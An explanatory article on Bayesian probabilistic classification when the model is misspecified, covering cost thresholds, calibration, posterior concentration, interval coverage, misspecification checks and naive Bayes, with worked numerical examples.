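# Bayesian methods in probabilistic classification when the model is wrong

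## Bayes' theorem and classifiers that give probabilities

Classification assigns a label y to an input x, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email, a diagnosis to a set of symptoms, or a species to a photograph. A probabilistic classifier gives every possible label a probability for a given input, instead of only choosing a label. Bayesian methods are one way to obtain those probabilities. They use Bayes' theorem to combine a prior, which expresses what is plausible before seeing any data, with a model of how the data arise. Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace found the theorem independently in the eighteenth century. The model is rarely exactly right, so much research examines how reliable the resulting probabilities are when it is wrong.

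### Costs and the decision threshold

A label without a probability is enough when every mistake costs the same, which is rare in practice. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost, computed from the probability of each label given the input. This sometimes means acting as if the less probable label were true. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

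With two labels the rule reduces to a threshold. Let p be the probability of the positive label, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Predicting "positive" then costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, and predicting "negative" costs $p\,C_{FN}$. The positive prediction is the cheaper one when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

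The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, so the threshold is 4/(4+1) = 0.8. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is also the default in the software library scikit-learn. However, its *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

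Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. It loses the whole amount a by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of a by approving a legitimate one. Refusing and approving have the same expected benefit when the probability of fraud is (20 + 0.02a)/(40 + 1.02a), which is about 40% for a $10 payment and under 4% for a $1,000 payment. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) handles such problems with a separate threshold for every record, which requires a classifier that returns probabilities and not just labels.

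An alternative to the formula is to search for the threshold that gives the lowest total cost on held-out data. As Silva Filho and colleagues point out, this search has to be repeated whenever the costs change, while good probabilities work for every set of costs. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) lists the dependence on good probabilities among the weaknesses of cost thresholds, because a fixed threshold no longer guarantees any error rate in finite samples when the probabilities are overconfident. A plain threshold also forces a label in cases where it would be wiser to abstain.

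### Bayes' theorem and base rates

Bayes' theorem reverses a conditional probability. In classification it converts the probability of the input given the label into the probability of the label given the input:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P(y')}.$$

Here P(y) is the base rate of the label, and P(x | y) is the class-conditional distribution, the distribution of inputs among cases with that label. The denominator makes the label probabilities add up to one.

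Suppose that 1% of patients have a malignant tumour, and that a test comes back positive for 80% of the patients with one and 10% of the patients without one. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have a malignant tumour, and 80 of them test positive. Another 990 of the 9,900 patients without one also test positive. The probability that a patient with a positive result has a malignant tumour is therefore 80/1,070, or about 7.5%. In one survey, around 95 of 100 physicians estimated this probability at about 75%. They had apparently confused the probability of a positive test given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive test.

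The arithmetic is easier with odds. A positive result is eight times as probable with a malignancy as without one (0.8/0.1), so it multiplies the odds by eight, from 1:99 to 8:99. In a clinic where 10% of patients have a malignancy, the same result moves the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. Elkan proved the general formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. The formula assumes that the base rate changes but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. It also applies to true probabilities, so a classifier's estimates must be correct at the old base rate for the formula to give correct probabilities at the new one.

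If missing a malignancy is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold for a biopsy is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The patient at 7.5% is above this threshold, so she should have the biopsy, even though she is about twelve times as likely to be healthy as to be ill.

### Two meanings of "Bayesian"

A classifier may be called Bayesian because it uses the theorem above to compute label probabilities from class-conditional distributions. Mac Aodha and Siddharth's machine learning lecture slides, *Naive Bayes*, present classification this way. The best-known example, the naive Bayes classifier, treats the features as independent given the class. Textbooks often call P(y | x) a posterior, but "label probability" is a safer name because "posterior" can also refer to the posterior over parameters described below.

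Classifiers of this kind are generative, meaning that they model the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Discriminative classifiers model P(y | x) directly. Logistic regression does this by setting the log odds equal to a weighted sum of the features, $\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_k$ (*Discriminative classification with generative features*, 2025). In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) showed that logistic regression has a lower (or at worst equal) error rate than naive Bayes in the limit of unlimited data, but needs a number of examples proportional to the number of features n to get near that limit. Under suitable conditions naive Bayes needs only on the order of log n examples, so it can be more accurate when data are scarce. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to more than two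 classes and to the loss that practitioners actually minimise when fitting logistic regression. The pattern is less consistent in modern networks. For *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the networks behind current language models, from scratch on nine text datasets. Among six-layer models, a generative diffusion model led on small samples and the discriminative encoder overtook it on large ones, much as in Ng and Jordan's comparison. With one layer, only the encoder improved much with more data. With twelve layers, a model trained to fill in masked words, which falls between the two types, did best on the full data.

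The other meaning of "Bayesian" concerns the parameters θ of the model, and it applies to generative and discriminative models alike. The prior p(θ) is a distribution over parameters before any data. The likelihood is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the observed data D; for a discriminative model it is the product $\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$. Bayes' theorem turns the two into the posterior,

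$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'},$$

and the classifier then averages the predictions of all parameter values, with the posterior as the weights. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Suppose a certain sender's mail is spam either 90% or 60% of the time, and the prior gives each rate a probability of one half. One message arrives and is spam. The likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.6, so the posterior probabilities are 0.6 for the 90% rate and 0.4 for the 60% rate. The posterior predictive probability that the next message is spam is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. Someone who kept only the more probable rate would use 0.9 instead. If deleting a good email is four times as bad as letting spam through, the threshold for deletion is 0.8, so the next message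 would be kept under the posterior predictive but deleted under the single rate.

Picking the single most probable parameter value is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. It uses a prior and Bayes' theorem, yet *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) calls it "not at all Bayesian", because the distinguishing feature of the Bayesian approach is averaging, or marginalisation. A flat prior has no effect on which parameter value is most probable, but it may have a large effect on the average. *Bayesian inference* (2024) similarly treats the law of total probability, which says to sum over the hypotheses, as more distinctive of the approach than Bayes' theorem itself. Ordinary neural network training is a crude special case of this averaging, which *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) describes as using a posterior with all its weight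 on one point. How much this loses depends on how sharply the true posterior peaks.

A classifier can fit one meaning without the other. Naive Bayes with probabilities taken directly from the training counts uses the theorem to get its labels but puts no distribution over parameters. Logistic regression with a posterior over its weights has such a distribution but doesn't use the theorem to get its labels. The two can also be combined. Prémont-Schwarz (2023), in *Naive Bayes*, a university lecture, covers Bayesian parameter learning as a separate topic within naive Bayes. Laplace smoothing is a simple version that is already common practice. Ng and Jordan's naive Bayes uses it, adding one to each count, so that a word found in all three of three spam messages gets probability (3+1)/(3+2) = 0.8 rather than 1. This is the posterior predictive probability under a uniform prior on the word's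 frequency.

### Error rate, proper scores and calibration

The error rate, also called expected 0-1 loss, is the share of inputs given the wrong label, $P(\hat{y}(x) \neq y)$. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) defines the Bayes-optimal classifier as the one that picks, for each input, the label with the smallest probability-weighted loss. When all errors have equal loss, this is the most probable label, $\arg\max_y P(y \mid x)$, and no rule that uses the same features has a lower error rate. The Bayes-optimal classifier serves mainly as a benchmark because it requires the true label probabilities, and a classifier that is Bayesian in either sense may do worse.

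In the tumour example with equal costs, the Bayes-optimal classifier labels every patient healthy, because the probability of malignancy is far below one half even after a positive test. Its error rate is 1%, compared with 10.1% for following the test. With the 20-to-1 costs, following the test is better, because its total cost per 100 patients is 9.9 + 0.2 × 20 = 13.9 units, compared with 20 for labelling everyone healthy.

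The error rate also doesn't depend on how confident the classifier was, so a label predicted with probability 51% counts the same as one predicted with 99%. Two common scores use the probabilities. Let $s$ be the vector of stated probabilities, and let $y_j$ be 1 if label $j$ occurred and 0 otherwise.

- Log loss is $-\ln s_y$, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label that occurred. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. Giving zero probability to something that then happens costs an infinite amount.
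- The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950, is $\sum_j (s_j - y_j)^2$. The same forecast scores 0.08 or 1.28. It runs from 0 to 2, though many authors now halve it.

Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures the cost of stating the wrong probabilities. If q is the true distribution over labels,

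$$D(q \,\|\, s) = \sum_j q_j \ln \frac{q_j}{s_j},$$

which is the extra expected log loss from predicting with s when q is true. If an event has a true probability of 80%, a forecaster who says 80% has an expected log loss of 0.500, and one who says 50% has 0.693. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.193.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. For two labels the definition is

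$$P(Y = + \mid f(X) = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s,$$

so that of the cases given 80%, 80% turn out positive. No single forecast can show whether this holds. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts, in which it rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, somewhat more often than stated. With more than two labels the word has stronger and weaker meanings. Confidence calibration checks only the probability of the top label, whereas multiclass calibration requires the whole vector of probabilities to match the frequencies.

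A calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 1% of patients have a malignancy, giving every patient a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those who have one from those who don't. Proper scores penalize both miscalibration and this failure to distinguish cases, and Silva Filho and colleagues separate the two losses in an example with ten cases and three labels. Four of the cases receive the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0), although the true split among them is 75% to 25%. The mean log loss over all ten cases is 1.12. Of this, 0.29 is calibration loss, the divergence between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies among cases with the same vector. The other 0.83 is refinement loss, which arises when cases with different labels receive the same vector. Adjusting the probabilities after training can remove the calibration loss, but reducing the refinement loss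 requires a classifier that distinguishes more of the cases.

### When the true distribution is among the candidates

Bayesian averaging has strong guarantees under realisability, the assumption that the true distribution is among the candidates and has positive prior probability. In the simplest case, there are finitely many candidates h with prior weights π(h), and one of them, h\*, generated the labels independently given the inputs. Each new observation multiplies the posterior odds of a rival h against h\* by the ratio of their probabilities for the observed label. On average, the logarithm of those odds falls by the KL divergence between their predictions, so the weight of any distinguishable rival shrinks exponentially. If an event has probability 80% under h\* and 50% under the rival, the divergence is the 0.193 from above, which adds up to about 19 over 100 observations. If the two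 started at even odds, the odds on the rival are then typically around 4 in a billion.

There is also a bound on the cost of learning. Suppose that the classifier predicts labels one at a time and updates after each. Its total log loss over n labels is

$$-\ln \sum_h \pi(h) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_h(y_i \mid x_i) \;\le\; -\ln \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{h^*}(y_i \mid x_i) + \ln \frac{1}{\pi(h^*)},$$

because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates the last term is 6.9, and it stays 6.9 however long the sequence runs. The inequality would hold for any candidate in place of h\*, true or false. Realisability matters because no forecaster can beat the true distribution in expected log loss, so the 6.9 caps everything that the classifier loses through ignorance of which candidate is right. Averaged over n cases, the expected KL divergence from the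 truth is at most 6.9/n.

Under the stronger assumption that the true hypothesis is drawn from the prior, the posterior predictive is the exact probability of the label given the data. Thresholding it then minimises expected cost at every sample size, however small, and for any misclassification costs. Its probabilities are also calibrated on average over draws of the hypothesis from the prior.

With enough data, a single fitted model does as well as averaging over candidates. For unequal misclassification costs, Parra and co-authors showed that thresholding the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable, is asymptotically optimal under realisability, meaning that the model includes the true label probabilities. They treated the misspecified model, in which no candidate generated the data, as a separate case. Under realisability, the practical advantage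 of averaging is therefore in small samples, where several candidates still fit the data but give different predictions for the next label.

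## What it means for a classification model to be wrong

The guarantees under realisability require one candidate to be exactly true. Let $p_0$ be the distribution that generated the data, and let $p_\theta$ be the candidate with parameters θ. The model is correctly specified if $p_\theta = p_0$ for some θ, and misspecified otherwise. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) uses this definition and leaves open whether the model or the data are at fault. For example, an outlier may be a recording error, or it may come from a part of the process that the model leaves out.

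A discriminative classifier models only P(y | x), so it is correctly specified if some θ gives the true label probabilities for every input. A generative classifier also models the distribution of the inputs, so it can be misspecified even when its label probabilities are correct. This happens if both class-conditional distributions are wrong by the same factor at each input, because the factor cancels in Bayes' theorem.

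*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons why misspecification is so common. Often nobody knows the true distribution. Sometimes people know it but choose a simpler model because the exact one would take too much time or computing power.

### Kinds of misspecification

A model may be wrong about how features depend on each other. Suppose that the words "winner" and "prize" always appear together, in 40% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, and that half of all mail is spam. Seeing the pair multiplies the odds of spam by 8, so the true probability is 8/9, or 89%. A model that treats the words as independent within each class multiplies the odds by 8 twice and gives 64/65, or 98.5%. Models that allow some dependence can still get it wrong. A typical case, according to Bochkina (2022) in *Bernstein - von Mises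 theorem and misspecified models*, is using pairwise dependence to approximate a more complex structure, usually to save computing time.

The assumed noise distribution can be wrong even when the rest of the model is right. In an example from Fortunati and colleagues, the data follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, but the analyst fits a Gaussian. To see how this affects a classifier, suppose that a blood measurement is centred on −1 in healthy patients and +1 in ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that the groups are equally large. For a measurement of x, Gaussian noise gives log odds of illness of 2x, so a patient with a measurement of 4 has a 99.97% probability of being ill. With Laplace noise the log odds never exceed 2.83, and the true probability is 94.4%. The Gaussian model's probability that this patient is healthy is therefore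 too low by a factor of more than 150. Its labels are still the best possible when both kinds of error are equally bad, because the boundary is at zero under either distribution.

A similar result holds for regression. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normal errors can still learn the correct regression function. The harm from a wrong noise distribution therefore depends on what the user wants from the model.

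A third possibility is that the class of functions is too small. For example, low and high readings of a hormone might both indicate disease, with a probability of disease of 90% at a low reading, 10% at a normal one and 90% at a high one. If the readings are coded as −1, 0 and 1, logistic regression on this number makes the log odds a straight line, which cannot be high at both ends and low in the middle. If the three readings are equally common, the best-fitting line is flat and gives every patient a 63% probability of disease. Labelling everyone ill then produces an error rate of 37%, compared with 10% for the Bayes-optimal classifier. Adding the square of the reading as a second feature makes the model correct.

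Finally, the training data may differ from the data the model is used on. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but P(y | x) stays the same, whereas the change of base rate in Elkan's formula alters P(y | x). Covariate shift does not by itself make a model of P(y | x) wrong. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of university slides, gives a short proof that the true parameters remain the best ones. At any input x, the extra expected log loss from using other parameters is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so its average over any distribution of inputs is never negative either.

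The shift does affect how much data the classifier needs. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied a model fitted by maximum likelihood to n training cases. They proved that, for a correctly specified model and large enough n, its excess log loss in use is at most of order

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n},$$

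up to a logarithmic factor. Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices in the training population and the population in use, which measure how much one case reveals about the parameters. They also proved that no other method does better by more than a constant factor. In the hormone example, suppose that only 1% of the training patients have a low reading and the rest are split evenly between normal and high, while in use all three readings are equally common. For the correct model with the squared term, the trace is 34.7, compared with 3 if there had been no shift. The same accuracy takes about twelve times as many cases, but the classifier does get there.

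The straight-line model never does. With unlimited data from the training population, it settles on probabilities of 0.3% for low readings, 14% for normal ones and 88% for high ones. Its error rate in that population is 10.8%, close to the minimum of 10%, so validation on held-out training cases would look reassuring. In use, its error rate is 37%, because it labels all patients with low readings healthy when 90% of them are ill. Its mean log loss in use is 1.93, whereas the flat line from the same model would achieve 0.66. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes the general problem that a misspecified model's best fit on the training inputs can be very different from its best fit on the inputs in use. Weighting the training cases would recover the flat line here, but this requires knowing how the two populations differ.

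Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is becoming a more realistic assumption, because modern models have enough parameters to approximate almost any distribution. Jewson is more cautious, saying that misspecification cannot be ruled out even in some very complex models. Flexibility would solve the hormone problem if low readings were reasonably common in the training data. It helps much less if there are none, because many curves fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for low readings.

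### Wrong priors

A prior that favours the wrong candidates is a different problem from a model that contains no right one. Suppose 60% of the messages from a source are spam, but the classifier starts with a prior equivalent to 20 earlier messages, only two of them spam, which gives a prior mean of 10%. If 60% of the new messages are spam, the posterior mean is 35% after 20 messages, 55% after 200 and 59.5% after 2,000. The prior has less influence as data accumulate because its weight stays fixed at 20 messages.

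Jewson notes that in models with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence falls as the sample grows, while more data generally cannot remove the effect of a wrong model. But a prior that gives zero probability to the truth and everything close to it has the same effect as leaving them out of the model, since no amount of data can raise that probability above zero. In models with infinitely many parameters, even a prior that does not exclude the truth can keep the posterior away from it however much data there is. Kleijn and van der Vaart mention documented cases of this.

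### Concentration on the KL-nearest hypothesis

The arithmetic by which rivals to the truth lose weight under realisability also works when no candidate is true. If two candidates h and h′ both have positive prior weight and the observations are independent, the law of large numbers gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{P(h\mid D)}{P(h'\mid D)} \;\longrightarrow\; D(p_0\,\|\,h') - D(p_0\,\|\,h).$$

For a classifier, the divergences are averages over the inputs in the training population. The candidate with the smaller divergence from the truth wins, and its odds grow exponentially. With more candidates, the weight moves towards the KL-nearest hypothesis,

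$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta D(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

which is also the one with the lowest expected log loss. Maximum likelihood converges to the same point. Fortunati and colleagues trace this result to Huber in 1967, with Akaike later pointing out the connection to KL divergence, and they call θ\* the pseudo-true parameter.

The Bayesian result is slightly older. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set of parameter values. This set may contain more than one point, and the posterior need not converge within it. Consider a fair coin and two candidate models, equally far from the truth, that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. Each toss moves the log odds between them by 0.405, up for heads and down for tails, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 100 tosses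 they are typically about 4 away from zero, which means odds of more than 50 to 1 for one candidate. After 10,000 tosses they are typically about 40 away. Most of the time, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one candidate, but which candidate that is keeps changing.

With infinitely many candidates, a unique nearest point does not guarantee concentration, because many poor candidates might together outweigh a few good ones. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved concentration under two main conditions and some technical ones. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be a distance that shrinks to zero slowly enough that $n\varepsilon_n^2$ grows without bound.

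- The prior must put weight of at least $e^{-Ln\varepsilon_n^2}$, for some constant L, on candidates whose expected log loss is within $\varepsilon_n^2$ of the best. The log ratio between each of these candidates and the best one must also have a mean square of at most $\varepsilon_n^2$.
- The model must not be too complex. At every distance greater than $\varepsilon_n$ from the nearest point, at most $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ convex sets should be enough to cover the candidates, and the data must be able to distinguish every set from the nearest point. A convex set here is one that contains all mixtures of its members.

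The posterior probability of lying further than a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon_n$ from the nearest point then goes to zero. Without the complexity condition, concentration can fail even when the prior gives positive weight to every KL neighbourhood of the nearest point, as examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) show. The conditions are mild for smooth models with a few parameters, but they can fail in large models.

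### Log loss and error rate

Concentration on the nearest hypothesis is good news for log loss. It may be bad news for the error rate, as a very small example shows. There are no features, and the label is 1 with probability 0.6. The model has two candidates, which give label 1 a probability of 0.45 and 0.95. Their divergences from the truth are

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.45}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.55}\approx 0.045, \qquad 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.95}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.05}\approx 0.556$$

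nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The expected log odds therefore move towards the first candidate by 0.511 per case. After 20 cases they have moved by 10.2, which corresponds to odds of about 27,000 to 1 if the prior was even. Chance rarely changes the outcome, since the first candidate is ahead after 20 cases in about 95% of samples.

With equal costs, however, the first candidate predicts label 0, because 0.45 is below one half, and is wrong 60% of the time. The second candidate predicts label 1 and is wrong only 40% of the time, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve here. Averaging doesn't help, because almost all the weight is on the first candidate. Before any data, the average of 0.45 and 0.95 is 0.70, so the classifier starts with the better prediction, label 1. A single case with label 0 multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by 11, which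 lowers the average to 0.49 and changes the prediction to label 0.

The two measures disagree because only log loss takes confidence into account. When label 0 occurs, the second candidate has a log loss of 3.0, compared with 0.6 for the first, and this penalty for overconfidence makes its overall log loss worse. The first candidate's error is smaller but crosses the threshold.

The first candidate is better for some purposes. With unequal costs, it leads to the wrong decision for thresholds between 0.45 and 0.6, and the second candidate does so for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.95. At the threshold of 0.8 from the earlier spam example, the first candidate, which is nearest to the truth in KL divergence, gives the better decision. A small KL divergence is thus a reasonable goal for someone who doesn't yet know the costs. Someone who knows them and cares about one threshold may prefer another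 candidate, which is why Jiang and Tanner, whose work Jewson reviews, replaced log loss in the update with the misclassification error.

### Spread and coverage

A posterior also expresses uncertainty about the parameters, often through a credible interval, which contains a chosen share of the posterior probability, such as 95%. A 95% confidence interval instead comes from a procedure that captures the target in 95% of repeated samples. The two intervals agree in large samples when the model is smooth, correctly specified and has finitely many parameters (the Bernstein-von Mises theorem).

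Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what happens otherwise. The posterior is still approximately normal and centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, which approaches θ\*. Its spread comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. Define

$$V = -\mathbb{E}\!\left[\nabla^2_\theta \ln p_\theta(X)\right], \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(X)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(X)^{\top}\right],$$

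with both evaluated at θ\* and both expectations taken under the true distribution. (The curvature formula in Jewson's review omits the logarithm.) The covariance of the posterior is then approximately $V^{-1}/n$, whereas the estimate varies from sample to sample with covariance

$$\tfrac{1}{n}\,V^{-1} J\, V^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because J is between two copies of $V^{-1}$. The two covariances are equal if the model is correct, since J then equals V, but they generally differ if it is wrong, because the posterior's spread depends on the noise the model assumes, while the estimate's variability depends on the actual noise in the data.

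Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a normal model that fixes the variance at 1 when the true variance is σ². The 95% credible interval for the mean has a half-width of $1.96/\sqrt{n}$, but 95% coverage requires $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If σ is 2, the coverage is 67%. If σ is 3, it is 49%, and it approaches zero as σ grows. If σ is 0.5, the interval is too wide and covers the mean more than 99.9% of the time. More data doesn't change these percentages, because both widths shrink at the same rate.

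Classifiers have the same problem. Suppose a dataset contains every message four times and a model of the spam frequency treats the copies as independent. This quadruples the apparent evidence, so the model's intervals are half as wide as they should be, and a nominal 95% interval again covers the true frequency only 67% of the time. Misspecification can also make intervals too wide, and the error can differ between parameters of the same model. For the straight-line hormone model with equally common readings, the 95% interval for the intercept has the correct coverage, but the interval for the slope covers its target about 98% of the time.

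The target in these calculations is θ\*, which need not describe anything real. In the hormone example, the best straight line has a slope of zero. A narrow interval around zero would correctly describe that line, but even with its width corrected, it would suggest that the hormone has no bearing on the disease, when a change in the reading can move the probability of disease from 10% to 90%.

### Detecting misspecification

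The posterior alone can't show that the model is wrong, because it only compares the candidates with one another. Even if the odds favour 0.45 over 0.95 by 27,000 to 1, both could be wrong. Detecting this requires comparing the model with the data.

Posterior predictive checks compare the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model. The analyst draws a parameter value from the posterior, simulates a dataset of the same size as the real one, and computes a statistic. After repeating this many times, the analyst checks whether the observed statistic is typical of the simulated ones. Suppose that the hormone study has 300 patients, 100 with each reading, and that 190 of them are ill, including 10 of the 100 with normal readings. Datasets simulated from the fitted straight-line model typically have between 52 and 74 ill patients with normal readings, so the observed 10 is clear evidence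 that the model fits these patients badly.

The result depends heavily on the choice of statistic. If the analyst had checked the total number of ill patients, the simulations would have centred on 190 and the model would have passed, because fitting the intercept already matches the total. Such checks are also lenient in general, because they use the same data to fit and test the model, and they are less able to detect errors in small samples. In the example with two candidates, a typical sample of 20 cases has 12 with label 1. Under the 0.45 hypothesis, 12 or more would occur about 13% of the time, which few analysts would find alarming, yet with those 20 cases the posterior already puts almost all its probability on the wrong classifier. With 200 cases, of which 120 have label 1, the count is more than four standard deviations above the expected 90, and the check would detect the error.

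Thomas and Corander (2019), in *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers*, instead train a classifier to distinguish real data from data simulated using the model's predictive distribution. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's odds that a point is simulated estimate the ratio of the model's density to the true density at that point. The average log ratio over the real data then estimates minus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model. An average near zero suggests a good model, and a t-test shows whether a negative average could be due to chance. Unlike the posterior, this gives an absolute measure of fit, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a single statistic. If the classifier is interpretable, it may also show which features of the data the model gets wrong.

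Thomas and Corander tested the method on a normal model with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, using data with a standard deviation of 3.01. They used 1,000 points to update the model and another 1,000 to validate it, with logistic regression on x and x² as the classifier. The estimated log ratios were accurate when the predictive distribution was close to the truth and biased when it was very far from it. The bias matters little for detection, because a model that far off fails the test.

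Failure to detect a difference is harder to interpret. Thomas and Corander warn that a large p-value may mean only that there were too few validation data or that the classifier was too simple. In the Laplace example, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the data differs from them by 0.072 nats, but logistic regression on x and x² cannot detect this because both features have the same averages under the two distributions. Even with unlimited data, its best fit gives odds of one everywhere, so the estimated divergence is zero. A classifier that could also use the absolute value of x would find the difference.

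Both methods test the model against the data at hand, so they cannot detect a shift that hasn't happened yet. In the shifted hormone example, 99% of the training patients have normal or high readings, so a check of overall accuracy would find little wrong. Once inputs from the new population are available, even without labels, a classifier can learn to distinguish them from the training inputs in the same way. That would show that low readings have become 33 times as common. We would still need some diagnoses from the new population to tell whether the model's probabilities for patients with low readings are wrong.

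## Naive Bayes and Bayesian networks: false independence, often correct labels

Naive Bayes is misspecified in nearly every application because it treats features as independent within each class, and real features seldom are. Its probabilities can therefore be far from the true ones, yet its labels are often as accurate as those of much more flexible classifiers. This accuracy puzzled machine learning researchers until the 1990s.

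### Adding up the evidence

With two labels, the independence assumption turns Bayes' theorem into a sum of log-likelihood ratios:

$$\ln\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}.$$

The first term comes from the base rates. Each feature then adds a positive amount if its value is more probable under the positive label than under the negative one, and a negative amount if it is less probable, so a user can see how much each feature contributed. With equal costs, the classifier predicts "positive" when the total is above zero.

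Training consists of counting. Suppose 400 of 1,000 messages are spam, and the word "prize" occurs in 80 of the spam messages and 6 of the 600 legitimate ones. The estimated frequencies are 20% and 1%, so the word multiplies the odds of spam by 20. Counting works less well for rare words. If "lottery" occurs in three spam messages and no legitimate ones, its estimated frequency in legitimate mail is zero, and the model assigns a spam probability of 1 to any message containing it, whatever else the message contains.

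With Laplace smoothing, which adds one to each count, "lottery" has a ratio of (4/402)/(1/602), or about 6. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) instead adds one divided by the number of training examples, which would give about 4,500 here. The two methods give similar ratios for "prize" (17 and 20), so the choice between them matters mainly for rare features.

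Numerical features need a further assumption about their distribution within each class. Across 28 datasets, Domingos and Pazzani averaged 77.8% accuracy with Gaussian distributions and 79.1% when they instead divided each feature's range into at most ten intervals and counted the examples in each.

### Double counting

Suppose the two labels are equally common and a test result is three times as probable under the positive label as under the negative. The true probability of the positive label, given this result, is 3/4. Suppose the dataset also contains the result four times under different names. Naive Bayes then multiplies the odds by 3 four times, which gives odds of 81 to 1 and a probability of 0.988. It still picks the more probable label, so the error rate doesn't change. But the expected log loss for these cases rises from 0.56 to 1.11, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving every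 case a probability of 50%.

The label can become wrong when other evidence favors the opposite class. If a second, independent feature has a likelihood ratio of 1/5, the true odds are 3/5, a probability of 0.375, so the best label is negative. The model's odds are 81/5, a probability of 0.94, so it predicts the positive label. That label is wrong in 62.5% of such cases, compared with 37.5% for the negative label. Two copies of the first feature would also cause the error, since they give odds of 9/5. If the contrary evidence is very strong, the model's label is correct again. With a ratio of 1/100, the true probability is 2.9% and the model's is 45%, so both give the negative label. With four copies, the label is therefore wrong only if the second feature's likelihood ratio is between 1/81 and 1/3.

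This assumes that both kinds of error are equally serious. At a threshold of 0.8, the decision is wrong even without contrary evidence, because the correct probability of 0.75 is below the threshold and the model's estimate of 0.988 is above it. Recalibrating on held-out data can correct some of the overconfidence, but a method that preserves the ranking of cases cannot move the case at 0.94 below one at 0.75.

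### When false probabilities give the right label

Domingos and Pazzani explained the accuracy of naive Bayes by separating probability estimation from classification. Its probabilities are correct only if multiplying the separate feature probabilities gives the right answer, but its label for an input is optimal whenever the label with the highest estimated probability also has the highest true probability.

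They prove that, with two labels, this condition holds in half of the space of possible true probabilities and classifier scores, while the scores equal the true probabilities in only a vanishingly small part of it. The result is weaker than it sounds, because a classifier that always predicted "positive" would also have the optimal label for half of all possible true probabilities. Their results for particular kinds of problem are more informative.

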